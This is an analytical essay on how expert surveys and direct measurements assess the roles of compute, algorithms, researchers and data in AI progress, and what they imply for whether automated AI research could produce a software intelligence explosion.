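CSET's respondents gave compute the most credit for the past decade's progress, but most of them did not see it as the main limit on their own work. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills were rated very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project by 90% of respondents, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for that last reason.

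These answers are compatible with compute having driven the field as a whole. Researchers tend to choose projects they have enough compute to run, so a lack of compute may limit which projects they think of even if they never reject one because of it. The most visible advances may also come from a few projects that use far more compute than is typical. Gelles and colleagues found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it and were also more likely to credit it with the past decade's progress.

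The emphasis on talent is compatible with the ESPAI, in which respondents expected a relatively small loss from halving researcher effort. CSET's talent question is about skills, while the ESPAI item halves the number of researchers and holds their quality fixed. A project can depend heavily on one person with a rare skill even if the field has many such people and could manage with half of them.

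CSET concludes from these findings that compute is not "an all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress. That seems right for AI research as a whole, since a policy changing the supply of chips would barely affect many projects. But the findings are much weaker evidence about how fast the most capable systems would improve with fewer chips, and Gelles and colleagues themselves note that compute was limiting progress towards more general models.

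### Why credit and sensitivity can differ

An input can account for most of a decade's progress even if halving a different input would have reduced that progress more. Suppose capabilities are proportional to compute to the power 0.3 and to the number of researchers to the power 0.7. If compute grows 1,000-fold over the decade and the number of researchers grows fourfold, the growth in compute multiplies capabilities by 7.9 and the growth in researchers multiplies them by 2.6. Compute contributes more because it grew so much more. But capabilities would end up 19% lower with half the compute and 38% lower with half the researchers. Someone who believed all this could strongly agree with CSET that compute drove progress and still give a higher ESPAI answer for researchers than for compute.

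CSET's scale also measures how strongly respondents agree that an input contributed to progress, not how large they think the contribution was. A respondent who is certain that data made a small contribution can strongly agree, while one who suspects that algorithms were responsible for most of the progress may choose a weaker level of agreement because they are unsure. The percentages in the table show how many respondents were confident, so they can't be converted into shares of progress.

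Earlier surveys used other questions. Gelles and colleagues describe one that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, in which respondents judged what would contribute most to developing human-level AI. Some algorithmic approaches came first, followed by computing hardware and then data. In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, most experts predicted that unlimited compute would increase progress by at least 50%. That is a low threshold, because an expert who expected an increase of only 50% would have to think that something other than compute would soon become the limit.

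### How opinion compares with measurement

Researchers have also tried to measure the contributions directly, typically by comparing how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same performance. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If those were the only two sources of progress, algorithms would account for a third to a half of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a later estimate for machine learning, in which 25–70% of gains came from algorithms, 30–55% from compute and 10–30% from data.

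The multiplicative reading of the ESPAI medians gave algorithms 48% of the combined contribution of hardware and algorithms in 2016 and 41% in 2022. Both figures are well within the measured ranges. This agreement means less than it seems to, partly because the ranges are wide and partly because the ESPAI's hardware item covers only falling prices, while the compute that labs use also grows when they spend more.

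The difference could be large. The same machine learning estimate found that algorithmic advances halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months, which would make algorithms about 10,000 times more efficient in ten years. If compute contributed about as much as algorithms, it would also have grown about 10,000-fold. If hardware prices fell 20-fold, as in the ESPAI item, labs would have had to increase their spending 500-fold to reach that growth. On a log scale, the price fall would then be about a quarter of the combined contribution of cheaper hardware and better algorithms, compared with the 52% or 59% that the ESPAI answers imply.

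These figures are illustrative, because a rate measured in one part of machine learning may not have held across the field for a decade. But they suggest that respondents either overestimated the effect of cheaper chips or included its indirect effects, such as larger budgets and new algorithms. The second explanation seems at least as likely. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) describes how faster hardware speeds up algorithmic progress by allowing more experiments, and respondents who worked in the field during those years would have seen this happen.

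Algorithms are also hard to separate from compute when an improvement works well only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a literature review and some small experiments in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If an advance needed both the idea and the chips, crediting the whole gain to algorithms understates how much the field depended on hardware.

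### More research on the same chips

The dependence of algorithms on compute matters most for a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised runaway speed-up in which AI systems improve AI software, multiplying research labour while the stock of chips stays the same. The ESPAI's researcher item is relevant to this scenario only if respondents imagined half as many researchers sharing all the existing computers. Respondents who pictured half the labs closing, computers included, were judging a smaller field with the same ratio of researchers to computers, so their answers don't show what happens when labour grows and compute doesn't.

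Even if all respondents held compute fixed, they estimated the effect of removing researchers, whereas an explosion depends on the effect of adding many more. Suppose one respondent thinks progress is proportional to the number of researchers. Another thinks it depends on whichever of researchers and compute is scarcer, and that the field currently has just enough of each. Both would answer 50. But with ten times as many researchers on the same chips, the first would expect ten times as much progress and the second would expect no gain.

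The undefined measure of progress causes a further problem. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a model in which software progress accelerates only if a parameter r exceeds 1. In a simple version of such a model, software efficiency doubles r times each time the total research done so far doubles. The value of r is lower if improvements quickly get harder to find, or if researchers working in parallel add little to one another's work.

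The same survey answer can support opposite conclusions, depending on how respondents measured progress. Suppose halving the number of researchers would have halved total research and, as in the 2016 median answer, reduced progress by 30%. If this means that software ends up 30% less efficient, r is about 0.5, and there is no explosion. If respondents measured progress on a log scale and software actually improved 10,000-fold, 30% less progress means an improvement of only about 630-fold. That is about one-sixteenth as large, so r is about 4, far above the threshold for an explosion.

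Historical data offer a more direct case for an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. It finds that software has probably improved faster, which suggests that r is above 1. But if labs' compute for experiments was also growing over those years, part of the improvement may have come from extra compute, which researchers wouldn't get with a fixed stock of chips. In that case, the effect of labour alone was smaller than the comparison suggests.

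Some researchers expect compute to be a serious obstacle. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers how much faster a decade's worth of progress would happen with advanced AI, and most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. Their answers are also opinions, but they address the relevant change much more closely than the ESPAI's researcher item does. The Chicago team's findings support the same view, because if important ideas show their value only in large training runs, a million automated researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

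Some forecasts assume this constraint. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the finding that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It models algorithmic progress as depending on compute for experiments. The paper acknowledges that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion and calls it contestable. So the forecasts can show what a slowdown in compute would do if experiments are the bottleneck, but they aren't evidence for that assumption.

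One weakness of the historical evidence for a bottleneck is that it comes from a period when labs could count on having more compute each year, so they had little reason to find ways of testing ideas with less. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to do so, and they might choose experiments better or learn more from small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the bottleneck argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. It also notes that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. The same analyses left out innovations that depend on scale, and including them makes an explosion look less likely. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear.

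On this evidence, forecasts of the effect of automated research should account for compute for experiments. But the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out an intelligence explosion, and the ESPAI answers do little to change that.

### A more specific question

A 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a much more specific question about AI progress. The respondents were eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting. They estimated the chance of a threefold speed-up in the growth of effective compute, meaning that it would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

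METR defined growth in effective compute as how many times as much compute developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. No single benchmark can compare very different models, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge the models' relative economic value.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold speed-up, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When respondents assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. METR also asked about each component of effective compute separately. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely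 to accelerate.

The ESPAI can't separate hardware from software in this way, because its items have no common unit. With METR's definition, respondents to an input item could estimate the factor by which effective compute would have grown over the past decade with half as many researchers and the same chips. Two people who gave the same answer would then at least mean roughly the same thing.

Even with precise wording, METR found signs that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently, and with only 18 respondents, a few different answers could change the medians. The choice of respondents also matters. In its 2026 work on surveys about AI use, METR recommends prioritizing managers and people who study productivity over individual contributors. The ESPAI selects people because they have published research, and they may never have decided how to divide a budget between staff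 and chips.
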